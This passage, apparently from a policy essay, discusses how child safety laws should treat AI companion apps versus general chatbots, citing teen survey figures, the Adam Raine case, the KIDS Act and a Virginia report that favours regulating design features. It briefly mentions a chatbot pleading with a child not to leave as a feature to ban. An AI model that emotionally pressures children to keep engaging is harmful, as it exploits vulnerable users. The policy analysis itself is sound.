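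Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues that companion apps should have their own category and safeguards, because a child who confides in an app built to be a best friend is in a different position from one who asks an assistant to proofread an essay. He is right that a proofreading tool shouldn't need the same rules as an app that simulates a boyfriend.

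His own figures, however, make the line harder to draw. In his survey with Patchin, 60% of American teenagers who used conversational AI turned to it for friendship and 49% for emotional support. Key4biz's *AI Companion* describes an Italian survey of 5,342 secondary pupils, 53% of whom had used AI at least once to let off steam or deal with a personal problem. Neither figure measures how many used a general assistant, or how often. But Adam Raine's parents say he began with geometry on a general chatbot and ended up confiding in it. A law limited to products sold as companions could easily have failed to cover his case.

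The KIDS Act avoids much of this problem by giving companions and general chatbots the same duties, so the distinction between them, as Roeingh observes, has little legal significance. The exemption for education brings back part of the problem, because a lonely pupil may confide in whatever chatbot is open, including a school's maths tutor.

Legislators could rely less on product categories by regulating particular features. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features rather than content and reviewing each law's effects after it passes. For example, a ban on pleading with a child who says goodbye could apply to a companion, a general assistant and a maths tutor without anyone first having to decide which of these a product was.
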